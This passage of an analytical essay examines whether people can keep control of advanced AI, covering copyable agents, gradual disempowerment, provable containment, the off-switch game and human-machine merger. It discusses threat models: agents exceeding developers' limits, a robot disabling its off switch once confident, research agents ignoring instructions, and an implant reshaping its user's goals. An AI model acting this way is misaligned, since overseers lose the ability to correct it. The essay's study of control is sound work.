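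A program's goal is harder to change once the program has been copied. A manager can talk to a human buyer who has misunderstood the aim and correct the mistake. But if the buyer is a program with 10,000 copies on customers' computers, the correction has to reach all of them, because any copy it misses can be copied again. An off switch has the same weakness, since it stops only the copies it can reach.

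A machine that works faster than people is harder for them to control, as Wiener saw. If it works 100 times faster than an employee, a supervisor who looks in once an hour will find that between checks it has done as much as the employee would in two and a half working weeks.

Developers can also run many agents in parallel, which divides a supervisor's capacity to respond among them. In October 2026, each researcher at OpenAI ran agents that did 5.7 days' worth of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). At busy times, two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working at once. Agents can also cause trouble together even when each follows its instructions. For example, if every trading program sells when prices fall, they may cause a crash that none of their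 owners wanted.

Developers can change a program's dispositions overnight, which nobody can do to an employee. This helps them remove a bad disposition, but last month's safety tests may not apply to the edited program. Anyone else who gains access to the program can edit it too.

The people in charge can use the same abilities to strengthen their control, by testing a copy in isolation, slowing the machine down or restoring an earlier version. Control therefore depends largely on who does the copying and editing. In *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information*, Schroeder (2024) describes escape as essentially the possibility that AI systems might learn to build other AI systems and so multiply without human help. AI agents acted outside their developers' limits in 2026, and OpenAI paused some of its training after one incident, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI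 just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### Losing influence by no longer being needed

People could also lose control even if every machine did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human wants for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably willing and able to contribute. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has seen a society without it.

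Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they do useful work. If AI does that work, wages shrink and producers have less reason to make what people want. Firms would also come under pressure to hand decisions over to AI, since human oversight slows them down. People might stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, making their replacement more likely.

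In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people get richer from investments or state payments while machines direct a growing share of the economy. In the harsher one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive, and Kulveit and colleagues add that even a dictator needs police who will carry out orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated security forces could depend on its citizens, and listen to them, even less. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise expect a nation's power to depend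 less on its population and more on its supply of AI chips, because AI agents turn capital into labour.

Human culture has had a similar safeguard. Beliefs and customs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, because they needed people to spread them. If AI systems write, select and repeat cultural material for one another, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even if too few healthy people remained to sustain it.

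A remedy in one of these areas can weaken people's influence in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everybody an income. This would replace lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer relies on them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money lobbying for more automation. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could gradually lose influence even if every AI system followed its designers' intentions, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

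Oil states provide the best historical evidence for this argument, but that evidence is mixed. Norway found large oil fields in 1969 and remained a responsive democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when the money arrived. It still needed its citizens' work and taxes, though, so it is only a partial test of what happens when a state needs neither. Pensioners keep their votes and incomes even though many economies could manage without their labour. They too are only a partial exception, because their children and neighbours still work and expect to grow old themselves.

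The argument also depends on how far machines advance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If machines stopped improving while they still needed human judgment, the people who supplied it would keep some bargaining power.

### How much AI research still needs people

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of redundancy, because their researchers have the best agents and strong reasons to use them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The company acknowledged that some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose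 to delegate.

At this success rate, an agent saves less labour than it might seem to, because somebody has to check which attempts failed. If a task takes three hours, checking an attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task after a failure, then an agent with a success rate of 23 per cent saves about 11 minutes on average. At 46 per cent, it saves about 53 minutes. Doubling the success rate therefore saves nearly five times as much labour, and similar gains could continue until most of the remaining work was checking.

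The agents succeeded on 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first seven months of the year needed at least one human intervention.

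People also supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said a promising idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change to it. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

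AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a harder test. Researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of AI use, and six days. The original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data, and they answered criticism mostly by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time and how long the papers could be. The test had only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, the result fits OpenAI's finding that people remain central to its research.

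Workers can lose influence well before machines can replace all of them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. In another survey, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. These choices were hypothetical, but a worker whom colleagues would give up for software is in a weak position to object to how the company uses that software.

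Some researchers also want to remove themselves from the process. Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning a small language model's training by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night, and it found improvements he had missed. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he recommends that researchers let agents work without them wherever they can measure results objectively. He expects less from agents where results are hard to measure, so people may keep judging results for longer than they keep running experiments.

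### What the halting problem proves about checking machines

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that people cannot ensure control by checking every program before they run it, because no such check can be complete. The argument builds on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this correctly for every program and every input.

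The proof works by showing that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a checker can always tell correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it does no harm.
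4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops on I.

Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No perfect checker can exist.

The proof is sound, but it is about a checker that must be right about every program. It doesn't rule out showing that a particular program is safe. A program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to check. Despite the halting problem, programmers can write programs that they can prove will stop.

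Alfonseca and colleagues also set a strict standard for containment, requiring the controller to block all harmful programs and allow all harmless ones. People could settle for a more cautious checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program is safe. In step 2 it would reject the new program as soon as it found the harmful instruction, without working out whether T stops. It would turn away many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. The difficulty is then practical, since the checker might refuse nearly everything that made a successor intelligence useful.

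Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove properties of restricted programs, as they do for train scheduling. But they think a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language and information about the whole state of the world, so present methods of proof wouldn't work on it. This is a serious engineering objection, but it doesn't follow from the halting problem, because a programmer can write a simple, provably safe program in a fully general language.

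*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same negative result for arbitrary programs but draws a more hopeful conclusion. It recommends building AI systems from parts and operations already proved safe, combined so that the proof holds for the whole system. Engineers could build an unlimited number of systems this way, even though no test works for every possible system.

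Many neural networks have the useful property that they always stop, because each answer takes a fixed amount of computation. In principle, someone could test such a network on every possible input, but even short inputs allow too many combinations for this to be practical. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation, in which a separate program checks each output before it leaves the system and replaces any bad one with a harmless default.

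An agent complicates this because it calls a network repeatedly and may never stop. Melo and colleagues would add a limit on the number of steps, after which the agent must enter a final state. Writing the program that judges outputs is harder. It would have to recognise a harmful output in advance, including one that looked harmless and did damage only because of how people reacted to it. Even if a system is proved to satisfy this program, the program may not capture what people want. Norbert Wiener's warning to make sure that a machine's purpose is the one we really desire therefore applies even to a machine with proofs of safety.

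### The off-switch game

Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments works only if the machine leaves the switch alone. Even a machine with no fear of death could have a reason to disable the switch, because being turned off would prevent it from finishing its task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would do better to leave the switch working.

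In their game, a robot is considering an action that might be good or bad for a person. It can act without asking her, or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for her but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise. On average, acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If she is a perfect judge, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 10p. At p = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, so the robot does better to wait even though the action is probably good.

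Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, which simplifies to 10(p − e). For a robot that thinks the action more likely good than bad, waiting beats acting only while

e < 1 − p

| Robot's confidence that the action is good (p) | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which waiting is no worse |
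|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 5 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot can stop deferring to a person as it becomes more confident, even if its motives don't change. Suppose the person is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and p is the probability the robot assigns to its action being good. At p = 0.6, waiting for the person's decision is worth 4 and acting without it is worth 2, so the robot waits. At p = 0.9, waiting is worth 7 and acting is worth 8, so it acts without waiting.

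This may be good for her if the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But if the robot is overconfident and the true probability is 0.6, acting gives her only 2 on average, when waiting would have given her 4. Bypassing her also removes the veto that might have exposed the robot's mistake. Even when the robot is right, she can no longer change its course, so she has lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense.

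The game suggests that a successor intelligence would be less likely to defer as it learned more, because it might become surer of what people want and notice more of their mistakes. In the original game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Designers could deliberately keep the robot uncertain, but a robot that is too unsure of what people want is not very useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

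*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The robot in this analysis is still trying to serve the person. Suppose instead that the action is worth 10 to the robot whatever the person thinks of it, and that she allows it 60 per cent of the time. Acting is then worth 10 to the robot and waiting for her permission is worth only 6, and being unsure about her wishes gives it no reason to wait.

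Designers might instead try to make the robot value being correctable in itself. If leaving the decision to her adds a bonus of c to the robot's score, the robot prefers to wait while

e < 1 − p + c/10

With a bonus of 3 for being correctable, the human error rate below which the robot defers rises from 10 to 40 per cent at p = 0.9. Even a completely certain robot would defer to someone who erred less than 30 per cent of the time. But if the action were worth +1,000 or −1,000, the same bonus would raise the limit by only 0.3 percentage points. To protect human control when the stakes are high, the value of being correctable would have to grow with the stakes or take priority over the robot's other aims.

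Designers would also have to choose carefully what earns the bonus. A robot that valued only a working switch could leave it alone but talk the person out of pressing it. One that valued being switched off might provoke her into pressing it. Earlier researchers tried to make a machine indifferent to shutdown, but such a machine would have no reason to repair a broken switch. The game also takes the robot's values as given. Developers would still need a training method that reliably produced the right values and preserved them whenever anyone edited the system.

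### Understandable machines, divided power and property

Some writers think control can last because people can choose to build machines they understand. Schroeder argues that people control artefacts by knowing how they work rather than by watching them. He overstates the point, since brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anybody knew what it was. But brewers had plenty of time to learn from bad batches, and people might not have that time with a fast and capable machine.

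In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) wants AI systems to be built from separate modules arranged in levels, like complex software and living bodies. Today's neural networks spread what they learn across billions of numbers that nobody can easily interpret. In a modular system, experts could examine one module at a time and change any that behaved badly. Such a machine might still improve itself without supervision, but Erden thinks human guidance would be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability".

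The proposal rests on early demonstrations, and it may make machines harder to control. Erden thinks that present networks can't keep improving themselves because they lose old knowledge when they learn something new, and that modular systems would remove this obstacle. If so, the design that made machines easier to understand would also make them improve faster. Experts can understand a large piece of software if they have months to study it, but a machine that rewrote itself every day would change before they could finish. Companies would have to slow it down, and those that refused could overtake the rest.

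Other writers expect organisations to keep control even if no individual can. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence from what they call techne, the wider ability to solve problems using things such as tools. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, but people can now cross an ocean in hours because their techne has grown. Techne also varies more between people than intelligence does. A machine would therefore overtake the worst-equipped people long before the best-equipped, and Jebari and Lundborg expect a long transition in which human organisations could control AI.

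Their distinction suggests a further reason for optimism, because much of humanity's technical power is spread across many organisations. A chip factory depends on suppliers, power companies, banks and regulators, and a clever program doesn't gain control of them just by designing a better chip. Rival governments may be another check. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its data centres, and that this threat might deter it.

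But power may not stay divided. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Jakub Pachocki describes a future in which a data centre does the work of a whole research laboratory, and eventually of a company such as OpenAI or Google. A handful of people would then do what now takes a large organisation, a concentration of power he calls in some ways unprecedented. Many people who can now refuse to cooperate would no longer be involved. A slow transition wouldn't prevent this, since people could lose influence gradually through ordinary business decisions, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Threats of sabotage might stop one country from racing ahead, but they wouldn't stop all countries from automating at a similar pace.

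The economist Robin Hanson puts more trust in law than in shared values. In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares people living among far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people, they would have a reason not to rob people, because doing so would undermine those laws. People could then live well on their investments without understanding most of what the machines did.

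Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have often seized property and revoked rights, even when they depended on human labour. Machines could also keep strict laws among themselves but deny people the protection of those laws, as human societies have denied it to slaves and conquered peoples. Hanson's argument is strongest where human and machine property are so mixed, for example as shares in the same companies, that nobody could take one without threatening the other.

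Even secure property might protect people's comfort better than their control. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all capital, machines own the rest, and all capital earns 20 per cent a year. Machines reinvest all their returns, while people reinvest a quarter of theirs and live on the rest. After 20 years, people are more than two and a half times as rich, but their share of the capital has fallen to 38 per cent.

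## If people merge with machines, who is in control?

Supporters of merger hope that a machine that is part of a person could not take control from that person as a rival could. They assume that human wishes would still influence what the combined system does. One way to examine this assumption is to consider a person as machinery takes over more and more of her decisions.

### From 5 to 99 per cent machine

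Imagine that Ruth runs a fund for clinics in remote villages and makes 1,000 decisions a month about grants, staff and supplies. She has a brain implant far more advanced than anything that exists today. It produces some of her decisions, which feel to her like her own. Its share rises from 5 per cent to 50 and then to 99.

The share alone doesn't show whether Ruth is in control, since someone who sets a thermostat controls the heating without deciding when the heater runs. A small part can also have a large influence. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers placed robots among insects. The robots copied the insects' chemical cues and movements so well that the insects treated them as their own kind. Even when outnumbered, the robots could change the whole group's decisions.

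A better test is to change Ruth's goal and count how many decisions change. Suppose she decides to put care during childbirth ahead of other treatment. This should change 200 of the 1,000 decisions, spread evenly between her own and the implant's. If the implant takes its goals from her, all 200 will change. If the manufacturer has fixed the implant's goals, the only decisions that change will be those she makes herself.

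| Implant's share of decisions | Changes if the implant takes its goals from Ruth | Changes if the implant's goals are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 190 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 99% | 200 | 2 |

When the implant makes 5 per cent of the decisions, Ruth's goals determine nearly everything, whichever kind of implant she has. She has time to review all 50 of its decisions, and she could manage without it. The main exception would be an implant that chooses which applications reach her, because those few choices would affect many of her other 950 decisions.

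If an implant with fixed goals made 50 per cent of Ruth's decisions, it would block half of the change she wants. She would need a log of whether her brain or the implant made each decision, because her own impression would be unreliable. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choices they had not made. By this stage Ruth may also be out of practice at the implant's half of the work, so she would struggle if it were removed.

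At 99 per cent, she resembles what *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) calls "technological artifacts mildly augmented by humans". She could still be in control, as the owner of a thermostat is, but only if she can find and correct the implant's mistakes. Suppose 10 of its 990 decisions go against her goals, and she reviews 100 at random. If she recognises every bad decision she sees, she has about a two in three chance of finding at least one. If she recognises only one in ten, perhaps because she can't follow the implant's reasoning, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. If she uses the implant to judge its own decisions, she may never find any.

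An implant could also pass the test by changing her goals. If its suggestions gradually convince her that city clinics matter more, her decisions will still follow her goals, but those goals will have come from the implant. To detect this, someone would have to vary the implant's settings and see whether her goals changed, or compare her current goals with a statement she wrote before the operation.

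### Being part of a person without obeying that person

Ruth might reply that the implant is part of her, so its decisions are hers. The best-known argument for this kind of view is the extended mind thesis. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a process outside the head counts as thinking if we would call it thinking inside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind but about 300 on the screen, including the time to choose and press the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it helps them think.

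Clark and Chalmers then apply the argument to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They point to four features of his case:

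- He rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can easily get at the information in it.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is there.

"The Extended Mind" (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as his memory. He relies on it constantly, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and consciously accepted its contents at some earlier time. The paper concludes that Otto himself is a combination of a living body and outside resources, though it questions whether the earlier acceptance is strictly necessary. In a hypothetical case, Ruth has an implant that makes decisions for her. She also relies on it constantly, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, but she never considered its new decisions before it made them.

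Even if the implant is part of Ruth, she may not control it. A phobia is part of a person too, but the person can't simply decide to stop having it. In another of Clark and Chalmers's examples, a twin of Otto has written 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. They also ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had tampered with, but don't settle the question. Either way, the person who altered the notebook would decide where Otto went.

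Otto automatically accepts what he reads in his notebook, which helps make it part of him but also leaves him without a check on it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic acceptance as the most common way that teams of humans and AI fail, and infers that people who use a language model well are consulting it, not extending their minds into it. It prefers the term "AI extender", from the researchers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which doesn't require automatic acceptance. Extenders carry risks that a notebook doesn't, because they adapt to their users. People may lose the skill that an extender supports or come to depend on the extender, and others may manipulate them through it. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark himself later recommended "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning that people should be as careful about what they hand over to AI as about what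 they let into their own minds.

Some outside supports already work against the people who rely on them. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett define hostile scaffolding as supports that depend on the same human capacities as helpful ones but exploit the user for somebody else's benefit. Electronic gambling machines are one example. They argue that when people hand over a lot of their thinking, such a support can manipulate the thinking itself. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* makes a similar point about phones, which hold part of their users' memory but are also tied to companies with their own interests.

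*AI as IA* (2025) considers someone who always follows an AI adviser on serious moral choices and can only repeat its reasons. A defender of the extended mind can say that the adviser's reasoning is the person's own. That may answer the complaint that the choices are inauthentic, but whoever trained the adviser still determined much of what the person chooses.

*Position* (2026), a paper that treats AI as part of the self, recommends replacing outside control of AI with "cognitive co-regulation", in which the human and AI parts regulate each other. This could work well while they agree. But Ruth keeps control only if her view prevails when she and the AI disagree, and mutual regulation does not guarantee that.

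### Strong and weak human feedback

Solé and colleagues sort combinations of humans and AI into three classes. In instrumental hybrids, such as a person with a robot vacuum cleaner, the human makes the decisions and the machine does a limited task. In co-operative hybrids, such as a researcher working with a language model, each side has its own abilities, and the partnership lasts only while their goals overlap. In integrated hybrids, human and machine parts share perception, control and decisions, as they might with an advanced brain implant.

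Integrated hybrids can be regulated or dysregulated. In a regulated hybrid, the human can still monitor, understand and limit what the whole system does. In a dysregulated one, human feedback has weakened but the connection remains close. Solé and colleagues call one form of this a "humanbot", for example, someone who becomes too attached to a chatbot that constantly encourages them. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) similarly interprets cases of "AI psychosis" as delusions spread across a person and an AI system. Solé and colleagues stress that this can happen to highly intelligent people. Illness, isolation or emotional strain may weaken their ability to correct the system.

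A simple model shows why a closer connection can help or harm. Suppose each exchange with a machine makes a person's error 10 per cent larger, and the person then corrects 20 per cent of it. After 20 exchanges, only about 8 per cent of the original error remains. If the person corrects only 5 per cent each time, the error is 2.4 times its original size after 20 exchanges and nine times after 50. A faster connection fits more exchanges into a day, so the error shrinks or grows faster, depending on how carefully the person corrects it.

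Solé and colleagues also define a system's agency by how much its own choices affect its chances of continuing to exist. Today's AI systems have little agency in this sense, because engineers can copy, pause or restart them without loss. Ruth would so have most of the agency in her hybrid, even if the machine's share were 99 per cent. But having the most at stake would not put her in control, just as it does not give a passenger control of a plane on autopilot.

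### When would a person and a machine be one mind?

If Ruth and her implant formed a single mind, it might make no sense to ask which of them was in control. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what forming a single mind would take, and separates this from whether humans and AI could become one unit of natural selection. Parts can reliably produce a result together without forming one mind. Shi argues that to form one, they must work together in a way that changes what the whole can keep in mind, retrieve and revise.

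Shi lists four signs of this deeper kind of integration. For Ruth, the implant's records would have to change what she remembers, and her memories would have to change its records. Their shared memory of an event, such as a clinic closing, would have to last beyond the moment. She would have to be able to use it for different purposes, such as planning, talking and deciding how she feels. If the memory turned out to be wrong, her brain and the implant would both have to revise it.

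| Level of integration | What it involves | Shi's view of its status |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | Removing the machine leaves the person's habits of thought unchanged | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | The machine organises information, while the person keeps the goals and judges the results | Common |
| Recurrent coupling | Each side's next step regularly depends on the other's | Emerging |
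| Partial integration | Shared records make the future of the pair depend on their history together | Possible |
| Full integration | Both sides maintain and revise the same memories of events, in line with human goals | Not established |

Shi defines full integration as including human goals, so a pair that shared every memory but pursued the machine's goals would not count as fully integrated. The account therefore does not show that a closer merger would keep humans in control. Shi also notes that a person can depend heavily on a system while having little control over it. To prevent this, Shi wants designers to separate storing information, drawing conclusions from it, and authorising action. Users could then inspect, reject or delete what the machine contributed. But this separation would slow down the combined system, a disadvantage for anyone who merged to keep pace with machines.

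### Would enhanced people have separate interests?

In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, the bioethicist Nicholas Agar argued against radical enhancement, meaning changes that take people far beyond present human abilities. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, sets out his reasoning:

1. Our values depend on the kind of beings we are.
2. Radically enhanced people would be a different kind of being, and would come to see their interests as separate from ours.
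3. Their abilities would be too far beyond our understanding for us to hold them in check.
4. Even if they treated us kindly, we would live under their rule.

Therefore, people should not create them.

Hughes, a sociologist whom Agar criticised in the book, replied in October 2026 that this is a weak argument against gradual human enhancement but a strong one against alien machine minds. People already use glasses, vaccines and cochlear implants without becoming a separate species. A woman who receives an implant for dementia still votes, pays taxes and loves her family. Enhanced people would arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, whereas companies are building machines they don't understand. Hughes therefore wants a "conservative immigration policy for machines", which would grant them legal status only as they earned people's trust.

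Agar had already answered part of this in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), where he pointed out that people should resist some changes, such as dementia, even when they happen gradually. Hughes's examples also resemble Ruth at 5 per cent. At 99 per cent she would still have her family and her vote, but most of her decisions would come from the sort of machine that worries Hughes. His distinction between enhanced humans and alien machines is useful while the two remain separate, but merger would remove much of it.

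The philosopher David Roden distinguishes posthumans from humans by their independence from human society. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) describes a network he calls the Wide Human, which includes people and everything that both depends on them and contributes to the network, even phones and toothbrushes. A descendant of this network, whether born or built, becomes posthuman when technical change lets it leave and function on its own, and its own descendants are posthuman too. Roden calls beings that leave in this way "feral". They need not be more intelligent than people, and the break could be gradual or partial.

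By this standard, Ruth is not posthuman even at 99 per cent, as long as her implant needs human electricity and repairs. A machine can therefore take over a person's decisions without leaving the human network. Roden's thesis is more informative about a later stage, when people can no longer influence their successors through that dependence.

Roden also argues that nobody can know what posthumans would be like until the process that produces them is complete, though he allows that people might be able to understand them. He infers that people have an interest in creating posthumans, or becoming them, so that they can judge the result. Anyone who wants to keep control has reason to be wary, because by the time people could make that judgment, posthumans would no longer depend on them. Roden replies that a strict ban on uncertain technology would forbid nearly everything, while a milder rule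 would require evidence of danger that may not exist in advance. This is a good argument against a total ban, but the lack of evidence is also a reason to take small, reversible steps.

### Would the person survive?

Susan Schneider, the philosopher who called the reasoning behind merger "very twisted", doubts that the person who sets out to merge would still exist at the end. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a package called Merge. Over five years, it gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to remote computers. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is:

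- If a person is a particular living brain, the customer dies when the brain is replaced.
- If a person is a pattern of memories, beliefs and character, the customer may survive, provided that the changes are not too great.
- If a person is a soul, survival depends on whether the soul stays with the new system.
- If the self is an illusion, there was never anyone to survive.

Many supporters of merger think of a person as a pattern, like software that can run on different machines. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), Schneider tests this view with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan he is still in the scanner and still ill, while the android goes off to live his life. Both have his pattern, but they are two different people, so having the pattern can't be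 enough to make someone Jake.

Gradual replacement avoids part of this problem, because Ruth never wakes up beside a copy of herself. But once most of her decisions come from software, the manufacturer could run a second copy of it, and both might claim the right to manage the fund. Turner and Schneider also object that a program is abstract, like an equation, while a mind exists at a particular time and place. A supporter of the pattern view can reply that a running program also exists at a particular time and place. Since nobody has settled the question, Turner and Schneider provisionally recommend biological enhancement over chips that replace parts of the brain.

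Survival and control are separate. People who write a will can have their wishes carried out after they die, and Ruth's implant might likewise serve her original goals after she has ceased to exist. Ruth might also survive every operation but end up wanting something else.

### Approving each step but not the result

Value drift can greatly change what people care about, even if they regret none of their decisions at the time. Suppose Ruth accepts an upgrade only if it preserves at least 90 per cent of her present concern for remote villages. Each upgrade preserves 92 per cent, so she accepts them all. After ten upgrades, 43 per cent of her original concern remains, and after thirty, only 8 per cent. Each time, she compares the next version of herself with the current one, whose standards have already changed.

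Ruth could instead compare every upgrade with what she wanted at the start. If she refused to fall below 80 per cent of her original concern, she would stop after two upgrades. But a fixed standard would also rule out changes for the better, such as learning that the villages need roads more than clinics. Most adults want things they would have rejected at ten, and few think of this as losing control. It matters whether she could examine the reasons for a change and refuse it, and whether the change mainly benefited somebody else.

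Drift may be hard to avoid in a very capable mind. TsviBT (2024) argues in *TsviBT's Shortform* that such a mind must have a source of new knowledge, and that gaining this knowledge changes the mind deeply enough to put pressure on everything in it. Outsiders may also be unable to judge the result. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* predicts that present moral ideas will stop applying as civilisations diverge from ordinary humans, and asks what the murder of one individual would mean to a mind the size of a planet. The essay treats this as a reason to keep future civilisations human. A milder precaution would be to pause between upgrades and let people who have not been upgraded help decide whether to continue.

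### Control by an enhanced few

Even if Ruth kept all her original goals, her control would not give humanity control. Suppose ten million people, about one in 800, received implants that let each do the work of a thousand. Together they could do the work of ten billion people, more than everyone else combined. They might keep perfect control of their machines while the rest of the world had very little say. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Nicholas Agar*, Agar feared that this could lead to posthumans tyrannizing humans.

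Enhanced people might also claim a moral right to come first. Some philosophers base moral status on a being's interests, and *The perils of post persons* accepts that, on such theories, beings with more powerful interests could deserve a higher status than ordinary adults have now. Enhanced people who believed this could put their own interests first and still think they were being fair.

Hughes thinks billionaires already pose this danger, because their wealth buys them political power, surveillance and control over information. His remedy is to give many people access to the new technologies. In an earlier article, *Beyond the human race and human racism*, he expected future politics to divide people who want to share them from those who side with companies and governments that withhold them.

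Wide access would reduce the gap between users, but it would not give them control over their suppliers. Turner and Schneider mention fictional worlds in which companies or governments hack people's thoughts or cut off their implants. Less dramatic harm is also possible. *The cognitive and moral harms of platform decay* (Ardoline and Lenzo, 2025) describes how online platforms attract people with useful free services, then sell access to them to business customers. It argues that when such a platform gets worse, it damages the thinking of people who rely on it. If one company supplied everyone's implants, a single update could change what billions of people wanted. A right to inspect and refuse updates would protect people somewhat, but those who refused for long might fall behind.

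## What became of the older parts when larger living systems formed?

When D. Scott Phoenix urged people to merge with AI, he compared this to the merger of simple cells that produced the ancestors of today's complex cells. One partner in that merger became the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that releases energy from food. Its lineage has survived, with hundreds of mitochondria in a typical human cell, but it does not control the cell. Mitochondria cannot live alone, and nearly all the instructions for building them are now in the cell's nucleus.

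Similar changes have happened several times, as molecules joined into cells, cells into bodies, insects into colonies and people into states. A cell has no goals of the kind people have, so it can't lose control in Chin and colleagues' sense. But researchers can still ask of each case whether the older kind of unit survived, whether it can still reproduce independently, and whether it steers the larger system, meaning that its own tendencies largely determine what that system does.

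### Major evolutionary transitions

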